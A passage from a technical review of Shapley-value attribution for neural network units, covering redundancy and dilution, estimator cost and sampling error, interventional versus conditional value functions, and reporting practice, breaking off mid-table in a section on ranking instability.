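With a zero baseline, the eight coalitions of example network 1 have these values:

| Units on | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A adds 1 if B is still off and 0 if B is already on. A comes before B in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5. B also gets 0.5 by the same argument, even though its weight is larger. C gets 0.4 because it adds 0.4 in every order. The scores sum to 1.4.

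In example network 2, the scores are 2, 0 and 1.5. B scores 0 even though its activation always equals A's, because it adds nothing to the value of any coalition.

### Where the interaction goes

The interaction term that separates removal from restoration also explains where Shapley values fall. For two units *i* and *j*, let *sᵢ* = *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅) be what *i* adds alone, and let

*I* = *v*({*i*, *j*}) − *v*({*i*}) − *v*({*j*}) + *v*(∅)

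be their interaction. As before, the removal score is the score for switching the unit on alone plus the interaction. The Shapley value is the average of the two, so

| Score of unit *i* | Value |
|---|---|
| switched on alone | *sᵢ* |
| Shapley value | *sᵢ* + *I*/2 |
| removed from the full model | *sᵢ* + *I* |

In example network 1, C does not interact with A or B, so the identity applies directly to A and B. Their interaction is −1, and A scores 1, 0.5 and 0 by the three methods. C scores 0.4 by all three, so A ranks below C by removal and above it by the other two methods. For min(*a*, *b*), where the interaction is +1, each unit's Shapley value is again 0.5. All three methods agree when there are no interactions and they use the same baseline, as in example network 2.

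With more units, each score is a sum of pieces *c*(*R*). Switching a unit on alone counts only its own piece, removing it counts the full value of every piece that contains it, and the Shapley value divides each of those pieces by the number of units in *R* before adding them.

Any scores for A and B that add up to their joint effect, including IG scores, must split the interaction between the two units. Shapley values deduct 1/2 from each unit. IG deducts 2/3 from A and 1/3 from B on the straight path, and the full amount from B on a path that switches A on first.

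Averaging a head's removal and restoration scores is a version of this compromise that takes little compute. The average is the head's Shapley value in a game with two players, the head and everything else in the network. Computed from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements in GPT-2 small, it is 1.43 for name mover 9.9 and 0.60 for head 8.6, which ranks first by removal. A game among all 144 heads would give different values because it divides interactions among three or more heads more finely.

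How much the method changes the scores depends on how strongly the units interact. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, tested all 256 coalitions of eight attention heads in small transformers that had learned modular arithmetic. The exact Shapley scores correlated at 0.84 with scores from replacing one head at a time with its mean, and at 0.83 with scores from replacing it with zeros. These correlations are high, but heads with similar scores could still swap ranks.

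### Dilution

Equal sharing lowers the rank of any mechanism that the network has copied. Suppose the capped term of example network 1 has several copies of A, each sufficient alone, while C still contributes 0.4. Each copy then scores:

| Number of copies | Switched on alone | Shapley value | Removed | Shapley value, pairwise terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
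| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

With three copies, each ranks below C, although together they still supply 1 of the output's 1.4. An auditor who reads only the top of the list would find C and miss the larger mechanism.

The last column gives the scores from an estimator that stops at pairs to save computation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores each attention head by its own term plus half of each of its pairwise interactions, and prunes the lowest-scoring heads. With three copies, this formula gives each copy 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, because it omits the three-way interaction of +1, which would add 1/3 to each copy's score. Pruning the lowest scores could then delete every copy. The paper's value function is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, so its scores also do not show whether the model's output depends on the heads.

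*Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) derives the same halved score for an input feature with a fully correlated copy. It proposes ignoring what a feature adds to coalitions that already contain a near-duplicate. If the average then covers only the remaining coalitions, A and B each get 1. This avoids dilution but violates efficiency, because the scores add up to 2.4, as they do when each unit is switched on alone.

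Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores are correct shares and that the mistake is to rank them separately. The copies' scores add up to 1 however many copies there are, which puts the mechanism back above C. Summing the scores works only if the investigator knows which units belong to the same mechanism.

Another option is to report interactions alongside the scores. If A scores 0.5 and has an interaction of −1 with B, a reader can see that the two units overlap. But this evidence of redundancy also weakens with more copies, because the Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over coalitions of the other units. With three copies, a pair has an interaction of −1 when the third copy is off and 0 when it is on, so the index is −0.5. With *k* copies, the index is −1/(*k* − 1).

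Some critics object to Shapley values for the opposite reason, that they credit unnecessary variables. *MinShap* (2026) uses a chain of three variables in which each is the previous one plus noise, and the outcome is the last variable plus noise. Once the last variable is known, the first two don't help predict the outcome. Yet of the 3 units of variance that the variables explain, the Shapley values assign 0.33 to the first, 0.83 to the second and 1.83 to the last.

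*Feature Importance* (2023) argues that a variable with a perfect substitute should get a removal score of zero, since dropping it loses nothing. Both papers deal with predictive variables rather than hidden units, but A's score of 0.5 has the same limitation. It could belong to a unit that contributes 0.5 independently or to one of two redundant units, either of which can contribute the full 1. A pruner can delete one of the redundant units without loss, but not the independent unit.

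### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to large networks. Their main test used Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. The value function was accuracy on a random batch of photographs, and a removed filter always output its average value. The algorithm puts the filters in a random order, removes them one by one and records how much accuracy drops after each removal.

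Two shortcuts reduce the computation this procedure needs. Removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks the network, so the algorithm stops there and assigns zero to the filters that remain in that order. This skips more than 90% of the runs. The algorithm also treats the search for the top 100 filters as a bandit problem. It computes a confidence interval for each filter's score and keeps sampling only the filters whose interval contains the current 100th-largest score, so filters near the cutoff get the most samples. On a smaller network, this took 8.7% of the samples that uniform sampling needed, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988.

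Scoring Inception-v3 still took about 45 million forward passes and 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing the highest-scoring filters had a large effect:

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| top 10 | 38% |
| top 20 | 8% |
| top 30 | chance |
| 20 at random | unchanged |

It took twice as many filters to reach chance accuracy with neuron conductance, the version of IG that follows the input path, as with Shapley scores. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of averaging over coalitions, because the Shapley scores also measured accuracy directly and used 25,000 images, while the conductance scores averaged over 100.

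The ranking also depends heavily on the value function. When Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by how much they helped an attacker fool the network, the ranking correlated at only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy. In a face-based gender classifier, they removed the filters with the most negative effect on a demographically balanced test set, and accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

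Because the network is fragile, these scores are lower for redundant filters than example network 1 would suggest. As a rough model, suppose the network works until a tenth of its filters are gone and then fails completely. Removing one member of a redundant pair matters only if its partner is already gone, which is true about one time in twenty on average while the network still works. Each member therefore gets about a twentieth of the credit that an equally strong filter without a partner would get, instead of half. In a large, fragile network, Shapley values can thus be close to ordinary removal scores.

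Ghorbani and Zou also trained a smaller network with dropout, which they expected to encourage redundancy. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and it was more robust to losing its top filters. Dilution would produce this pattern, but they did not measure redundancy directly. Removing the top 30 filters still destroyed the network's performance.

### Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to several kinds of unit, a method they call multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis. Their simplest networks classify handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. They trained each network with no penalty or with an L1 or L2 penalty, which discourages large weights.

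The penalties made the networks depend on a few neurons. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance in those trained with a penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without one. Removing the other 160 made no difference to the penalised networks.

Pruning methods often use the size of a neuron's weights as an easily computed proxy for its importance. Dixit and colleagues tested this by correlating Shapley values with the average absolute size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required, and rose in wider networks. With a penalty, especially L1, the correlation was high at every width.

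They suggest that when a network needs all its neurons, influence is spread across many weights, so weight size is a poor guide to influence. When the network has more neurons than it needs, a few can dominate and acquire large weights, while penalties shrink the rest. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against other possible causes, such as the learning rate or the initial weights. Weight size may be a reasonable substitute in wide or penalised networks like these, though the evidence comes from small digit classifiers.

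They also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight parallel subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to two of them. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one A100 GPU. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts with the lowest arithmetic scores lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing just one high-scoring expert lowered it by a similar amount. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero.

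Removing 70 experts had a mild effect. Dixit and colleagues take this as a possible sign of redundancy, but it could also mean that the model hardly uses those experts for arithmetic. They acknowledge that individual scores cannot reveal overlapping functions and recommend analysing pairs of experts.

### What current estimators cost

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of units, which is out of reach even for the heads of GPT-2 small. Sampling makes the cost manageable. *Adalina* (2026) proves that the number of runs needed to get within an error ε with probability 1 − δ grows no faster than

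(*n*/ε²) × log(1/δ)

apart from a constant. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. For the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with ε = 0.01, the first factor alone is 143 million.

Most of the recent estimators get more information from each run by fitting a simpler model to the sampled coalitions and computing that model's Shapley values. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP fit linear models, Regression MSR fits decision trees and then corrects for their error, and OddSHAP fits polynomials. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions to be as informative as possible about the Shapley values, given the results so far.

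This November 2026 method chooses coalitions with up to 1,634 times less computation than its predecessor. At equal total time, it beats the fixed sampling schemes if each run takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. It therefore suits a few dozen attention heads in a large model better than the thousands of neurons in one layer.

Interactions among units are harder to estimate than scores for single units. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit decision trees to the sampled coalitions, compute the trees' interactions exactly, and sometimes estimate a correction for the trees' errors. For interactions among *k* of *n* units, where *k* is at least 2, their upper bound on the variance of this correction grows as *n*ᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples. With 144 heads and a fixed number of samples,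 going from pairs to triples raises the bound 144-fold. They recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. Across 54 datasets, their method had the lowest error with both small and large budgets.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a related method to prune attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Working on three layers at a time, they zeroed random sets of heads and measured accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. In early, middle and late layers, accounting for interactions when choosing heads preserved more accuracy than using a purely additive model. Interactions within a layer mattered more in the deeper layers, so additive rankings may be least reliable there.

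### Sampling error and close ranks

Sampling error alone can reorder units whose scores are close. Suppose we estimate the scores for example network 1 from ten random orders. A adds 1 when it precedes B and 0 otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely. Its estimate is the fraction of the ten orders in which it adds 1, while C's estimate is always 0.4. A wrongly falls below C in 17% of such runs and ties with it in another 21%.

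Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples per unit it takes to separate two scores:

samples = (*z*/gap)² × (σ*ᵢ*² + σ*ⱼ*²)

where σ² is the variance of what a unit adds from one sample to the next, and *z* is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. A has a variance of 0.25 and C has none, so separating 0.5 from 0.4 takes about 96 samples. If C's score were 0.49, it would take about 9,600.

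In experiments with input features, Goldwasser and Hooker could not verify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the cases in a credit dataset. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) reports a low Spearman correlation between rankings of the same words from different random seeds. More samples made the rankings steadier.

Sampling more orders does not help rank A and B, whose true scores are equal. Each order gives 1 to whichever comes first, so their estimates tie only if each comes first equally often. This happens in 25% of runs with ten orders and in 2.5% with 1,000. With more sampling, the estimated gap shrinks, but a spurious ranking becomes more likely. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026), which ranks materials databases, points out that no sample size can establish a strict ranking between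 players with equal values.

Better sampling designs reduce the noise in comparisons. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) tests all players against the same coalitions, because a ranking depends on the differences between scores. Another technique pairs every order with its reverse. A comes before B in one order and after it in the other, so a single pair gives both exactly 0.5. With three copies some noise remains, because the copy that comes second scores 0 in both orders.

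## Interventional or conditional Shapley values

The Shapley scores calculated so far set absent units to zero. A common alternative explains how an output differs from the average output, and fills in absent values with draws from the data. There are two main ways to make those draws, and they can rank different units first when units are correlated.

### Two meanings of "absent"

Let *f* be the output, *S* the set of present units and *R* the rest. Let *x* be the actual activations and *X* a random draw from the data. The two value functions are

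interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*xₛ*, *Xᵣ*) ]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*xₛ*, *Xᵣ*) | *Xₛ* = *xₛ* ]

The interventional version draws the absent values without regard to the present ones. The conditional version draws them only from cases in which the present units have their actual values. (Many papers call the first "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the second "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region that real data occupy.)

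Example network 2 computes *y* = 2*a* + 0*b* + 1.5*c*. Its output averages 1.75 over the data and is 3.5 when all units are on, so the scores must sum to the difference, 1.75. Suppose only B is present. In the interventional version, A is still on half the time, so the expected output stays at 1.75. In the conditional version, every case with *b* = 1 also has *a* = 1, which raises the expected output to 2.75.

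| Units present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Conditional | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The interventional Shapley values are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.75 for C. In the conditional game, whichever of A and B comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so they get 0.5 each, and C again gets 0.75. The top unit therefore changes from A to C. The network is linear, so its units do not interact, but the correlation in the data creates an interaction of −1 between A and B in the conditional game.

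Perfect correlation isn't necessary for this. If A and B have correlation *ρ* and are each still on half the time, the conditional values are

A: 1 − *ρ*/2, B: *ρ*/2, C: 0.75

so C overtakes A as soon as the correlation exceeds 0.5.

Even perfect correlation does not always make the two versions disagree. In example network 1, with all units on, both give 0.25 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.2 to C. Either A or B alone brings the first term to its cap, so how the other is filled in makes no difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the two versions coincide only when features are independent, which is too strong a claim about a particular network. The two versions disagree on the scores for A and B in network 2 because those units are correlated but not redundant.

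### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from nearly the same example. Two binary features are always equal, the model returns the first, and conditional Shapley values credit both equally. They regard this as a clear failure, because a variable the function ignores should get no credit. The Shapley axioms do not prevent it, because the null player axiom applies to the game *v*, and in the conditional game the ignored feature B adds value when it joins before A.

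Their diagnosis is causal. Observing that *b* is 1 tells us that *a* is 1, but setting *b* to 1 leaves *a* as it was. Pearl's do-operator marks this difference, and for a model's inputs it gives

E[ *Y* | do(*Xₛ* = *xₛ*) ] = E[ *f*(*xₛ*, *Xᵣ*) ]

which is the interventional value function. But what does it mean to set one feature of a real person? Janzing and colleagues avoid the problem by separating a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. A bank cannot change an applicant's age, but it can type in a different one. The only causal fact the argument needs is that the numbers entered determine the output.

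In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) apply the same requirement to the model itself. Under their Dummy axiom, a feature must score zero if changing it never changes the output. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also had non-zero conditional Shapley values. Someone checking whether a model ignores a protected attribute could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

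Conditional scores can make the opposite error. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a removals company whose model recommends every male applicant. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the conditional scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting, which hides that the model uses only sex. The interventional scores are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting.

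Merrick and Taly also show that an interventional score is an average of simple comparisons, each against one reference case. For network 2 there are four kinds of reference case, and the scores against them are:

| Reference case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| all off | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| only C on | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| only A and B on | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| all on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

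Conditional values have no such reading, because the set of reference cases changes with the coalition.

Interventional scores still depend on the data. If the company's model recommends only men who lift well, it treats the two features alike, but a man who lifts well gets 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because most applicants are men. Merrick and Taly consider this an artefact. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar example from Sundararajan and Najmi, accept it because a feature value far from its average does more to explain why the output is far from the average output.

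There is also more than one way to intervene. The formula above draws all the absent values together from one case, which keeps their correlations with each other. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method that Merrick and Taly discuss, draws each absent value separately. A third option is mean ablation. For example network 1 the choice decides whether C comes last or first:

| How absent units get their values | A | B | C |
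|---|---|---|---|
| drawn together | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| drawn separately | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| set to their averages | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If we draw A and B separately, both are off only a quarter of the time, so the first term is already close to its cap before either unit joins the coalition.

### The case for conditional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but their Kernel SHAP algorithm treats features as independent and so computes interventional values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, regard this as an approximation error. They warn that it "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and extend the algorithm to account for dependence. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop such changes, because they think SHAP should have been defined with the interventional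 value function that the original Kernel SHAP already uses.

One argument for conditioning is that scores should not depend on a model's output for combinations of values that never occur. The interventional scores for network 2 depend on its output when A is on and B is off, which happens on no input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker example, a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Choosing the third feature's value without regard to the other two almost always breaks that rule, and training does not constrain the model's output on such inputs.

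Two models can therefore agree on every real input and still get different interventional scores. For *y* = 2*b* + 1.5*c*, which matches network 2 on the data, interventional values give A's credit to B, while conditional values are the same for both networks. Someone who cares only about how a model behaves in use may well prefer conditional scores for that reason. Because interventional scores depend on unreal inputs, they can also be manipulated. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on every real case but not on the artificial combinations that the scoring method feeds it.

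The other argument is that features carrying the same information should share credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) reads the symmetry axiom as requiring equal scores for features that are "identically informative of the model's prediction", as A and B are. Sharing credit is useful in audits. If a bank removes race from its model but keeps neighbourhood, which is a proxy for race, conditional values can reveal the link, whereas interventional values give race zero because the model doesn't use it.

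Computing conditional values is hard because every coalition needs its own distribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) trains a second model to predict the original model's output when some inputs are masked. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard and tries using pre-trained models to compute it.

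### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. Interventional values describe a particular model, and conditional values describe the data it was trained on. For a linear model with coefficients *β* and feature averages *μ*, the interventional score is

score of feature *i* = *βᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*)

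Conditional values also split coefficients among correlated features. Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a model that predicted death within five years without using body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index importance and lowered the scores of the features the model did use.

Two further experiments favour one version each. In the first, loan applicants lowered their predicted risk of default by setting their highest-scoring features to the average, one after another, up to ten. Following the interventional ranking reduced the risk much more than following the conditional one. This was almost inevitable because the model is linear in the log-odds, so the interventional score *βᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) is the amount by which setting feature *i* to its average lowers the log-odds.

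In the second, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values found more of the true genes at every point in the ranking because they gave some credit to genes the model had dropped. But the sharing can come from the training method instead of the score. Interventional values also shared the credit when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes.

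The label "true to the data" also overstates what conditional values can show. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the meal raise blood glucose, but the meal is independent of whether the patient has diabetes. Yet conditional values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the meal could account for a high glucose reading. This is collider bias, in which conditioning on a common effect makes its independent causes appear related. Martin and Haufe remove it by intervening on the other features while observing the one they score, which requires knowing what causes what.

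Kumar and colleagues object to both versions and call the choice a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on the model's behaviour outside the data. Conditional values depend on which variables count as players, even when the model and the data stay the same. Suppose the output is min(*a*, *c*), and A and C are each on half the time, independently. When both are on, each has a conditional score of 0.375. Now add B, a copy of A that the output never reads, to the list of players. C's score rises to 0.417, while A and B get 0.167 each. Together, A and B score 0.333, which is less than A scored alone. In a fairness audit, listing a duplicate of a sensitive feature would change that feature's score in the same way.

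### Proposed compromises

Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020. These use the do-operator, but setting one feature can also change the features it causes. As Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) explain in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, the aim is to credit real-world features and not just the numbers entered into a model. The scores therefore depend on the causal graph. If A and B have a common cause, or A causes B, setting B does not change A, and the scores for network 2 are 1, 0 and 0.75. If B causes A, switching B on also switches A on, and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75.

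*Asymmetric Shapley values* averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes A, B gets 1 and A gets 0, the reverse of their interventional ranking.

Taufiq and colleagues propose to intervene but ignore any result that falls outside a region *Z* where real data lie:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | do(*Xₛ* = *xₛ*), *X* ∈ *Z* ]

They tested this on a model that returns the first of two features whose correlation is 0.85. Conditional values ranked the unused second feature first in more than 30% of cases, while their restricted values did so in 4%. They then changed the model's behaviour only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Interventional values ranked the second feature first in more than half of cases, compared with about 10% for the restricted values. They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, using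 a classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on irrelevant columns elsewhere. The restricted values ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

The compromise fails for exact copies, though. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if *Z* allows every combination of the individual features' permitted values, but in network 2, *Z* contains only states with *a* = *b*. Setting B to 1 and discarding every state with *a* = 0 is the same as conditioning on *b* = 1, so the restricted scores equal the conditional ones. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their scores become less causally accurate when the data occupy a thin slice of the space.

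In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead multiply the output for each coalition by the probability of the corresponding input. A feature is then guaranteed zero credit only if neither the model nor the probability depends on it. Taufiq and colleagues reply that this explains the product rather than the model. For example, if the output is exp(*x*₁²/2) and the features are independent standard normals, the product depends only on *x*₂, so *x*₁ gets no credit even though it alone determines the output.

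| Value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero baseline | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| interventional | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| restricted to real states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| causal, A and B have a common cause | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| causal, B causes A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| asymmetric, B causes A | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| output times probability (scaled up by 4, zero baseline) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

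All of these are correct Shapley values for network 2 except the asymmetric ones, which drop the symmetry axiom. Each of the three units ranks first at least once across the full set.

A more modest compromise is to report both parts. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates what the model does with a feature from what the feature's dependence on others adds. For network 2, one can write each conditional score as an interventional score plus a remainder: A is 1 − 0.5, B is 0 + 0.5 and C is 0.75 + 0. This shows both that the output does not use B and that B carries A's signal, but it requires computing both interventional and conditional scores.

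### When the players are hidden units

Almost all of this literature deals with input features. What follows for hidden units is an inference from its arguments, not a published result.

The interventional argument is simpler for hidden units. Janzing and colleagues had to distinguish a person's features from the numbers entered into a model to explain what setting a feature means. Setting a hidden unit just means overwriting its activation. This leaves open whether the network's behaviour after an overwrite is good evidence about how it normally operates.

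The main obstacle to causal Shapley values also disappears. The causal graph is usually uncertain for people or patients, but a neural network's computation graph is known and shows which units can affect which. This removes the choice of graph that changed the scores in the table. Neurons in the same layer share causes in earlier layers but do not feed into each other, so setting one does not change the others. Within a layer, causal Shapley values therefore equal interventional ones.

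Conditional values are less appealing for hidden units. They don't depend on the model's inner workings, which is an advantage when the model is a black box, but people score hidden units to learn about those workings. Conditional scores can't distinguish network 2 from the version that reads B instead of A. They can also change when the computation stays the same. Deleting B from network 2 leaves every output unchanged, yet A's conditional score doubles from 0.5 to 1 and A moves above C.

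Collider bias can also affect hidden units. Let P and Q be independent units that are each on half the time, let a later unit R be on when exactly one of them is on, and let the output be 2*q*. With P and Q both on, the conditional scores are 1/6 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/6 for R. P gets a nonzero score because P and R together determine Q, even though the output doesn't depend on P and P is uncorrelated with both Q and R. An investigator who looked only for correlated pairs would miss this.

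Conditional Shapley values are also harder to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no feature value recurs in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves a single example. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score. Hidden activations are mostly real numbers that seldom repeat exactly, and a layer can have thousands of them. Nearby values can be treated as equal, but in the diabetes data the scores changed with how close values had to be to count as equal. A more elaborate model of the activations would avoid exact matching, but the ranking would then depend on that model too.

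Conditional values are still useful for measuring how much a unit's activation tells us about the output. Suppose an engineer wants to predict network 2's output from a few recorded activations. B is as good a predictor as A, so it would be a mistake to ignore B because it scored zero. For someone who plans to change a unit, the interventional score is the relevant one, because editing B does not affect the output. An auditor who says that a behaviour comes from a unit is normally making a claim about what changing that unit would do, so interventional values seem the better default for hidden units. Choosing them does not settle how redundant units should share credit, since A and B in network 1 get equal scores in either version.

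### Units in different layers

When the units span several layers, setting one unit changes later ones, so the word "interventional" no longer identifies a single score. If an earlier unit is absent, a later unit that is present can either keep its activation from the intact run or have it recomputed from the altered state.

If an early unit E is on half the time, a later unit L copies it, and the output is *e* + 2*l*, then the output is 3 when E is on and 1.5 on average. Shapley values for the case where E is on can be computed by replacing absent units with their averages. If L keeps its recorded activation when E is removed, E scores 0.5 and L scores 1, in proportion to their weights. If L is recomputed, removing E also halves L's activation, so E scores 1 and L scores 0.5. Conditional Shapley values are 0.75 for each unit, because either unit's activation determines the other's.

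The choice matters even more for backup units. Take the earlier case in which unit M copies a signal and unit N takes over only if M fails, and set absent units to zero:

| Unit | Later units keep their recorded activations | Later units recompute |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 0.5 |
| M | 1 | 0 when removed alone, 0.5 as a Shapley value |
| N | 0 | 0.5 |

With recorded activations, the backup unit N stays at 0 when M is removed, so it gets no credit. If activations are recomputed instead, N takes over when M is removed, and the two units share the credit equally.

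Both columns describe real experiments. Holding later units fixed measures what a unit contributes directly, given what all the others did on this input. Rerunning them measures what the network would do without the unit, which is closer to what a pruner needs to know. Neuron Shapley reruns the later layers, so it belongs in the second column. A decomposition can again report both parts. Half of E's score of 1 is its direct contribution, and the other half passes through L. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* notes that causal Shapley values allow a similar split into direct and indirect effects.

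### What to state with the scores

The July 2026 taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution scores. The first items are the model and the exact output scored, what counts as a feature and how the features are grouped, and the baseline or reference data. The next items are the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that the scores satisfy, and the number of samples, seeds and remaining uncertainty. The last items are whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's weights, how they perform on tests of faithfulness and stability, and which known failures could apply.

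Giving the formula for the value function is safer than naming it, because the names are used inconsistently. The taxonomy describes the method of Frye and colleagues as interventional values restricted to realistic inputs, while Taufiq and colleagues treat it as a way to estimate conditional values. The name "SHAP" is also ambiguous, because its original definition differs from what Kernel SHAP computes.

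A report of Shapley values for hidden units should include a few details that a checklist for input features does not spell out. It should list all the players, since a layer's neurons and a hand-picked subset define different games. It should also say whether absent activations are replaced with averages, joint draws or separate draws, and whether later units are recomputed. For network 2, this description would be enough: exact interventional Shapley values for *y* with A, B and C all on, absent activations drawn together from the data, all three units in one layer, and A and B perfectly correlated. A reader could then tell that B's value of zero means the output does not use B, not that B's activation is uninformative.

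## Reporting groups and ties instead of a full ranking

Shapley values give A and B in example network 1 equal scores, however an experimenter fills in absent units. A sorted list still has to put one of them first, and readers may mistake that order for a finding. One response is to report such units as tied or score them together as a group.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no full ranking of interchangeable variables can have all the properties people expect of it. Their theorem, from May 2026, concerns the input features of a model that someone could retrain. It uses three properties of a ranking:

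- Faithful: whenever a model's attribution scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem also assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first feature scores higher and another, equally good, in which the second scores higher. This assumption is called the Rashomon property.

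To prove this, suppose model 1 scores feature *j* higher than feature *k*, and model 2 scores *k* higher than *j*. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say *j* above *k*. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for model 2, so it is not faithful to model 2. Putting *k* above *j* would also make a stable ranking unfaithful, this time to model 1.

Dropping any one property removes the contradiction. Ranking each model separately gives up stability, and a fixed arbitrary order gives up faithfulness. Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness and report a tie. If both orders are equally likely, any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

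The argument depends almost entirely on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues derive from symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model that predicts equally well, with the two scores exchanged. Correlation alone does not guarantee this symmetry, because the features must also matter about equally to the predictions. In records of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their order stayed stable across retrained models.

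### How often retraining reverses the order

The flip rate of a pair of features is how often retraining reverses their order, so a rate of 0.5 means either order is equally likely. Caraker and colleagues call a pair unstable if its flip rate exceeds 0.1. Their main dataset has 30 features measured on each of 569 breast tumours, which gives 435 pairs. They compared small neural networks with XGBoost, which builds predictors from many small decision trees.

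| What varied between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| neural networks, retrained | 380 (87%) |
| XGBoost, retrained | 162 (37%) |
| XGBoost, retrained on the same data and scored on the same test set | 102 (23%) |
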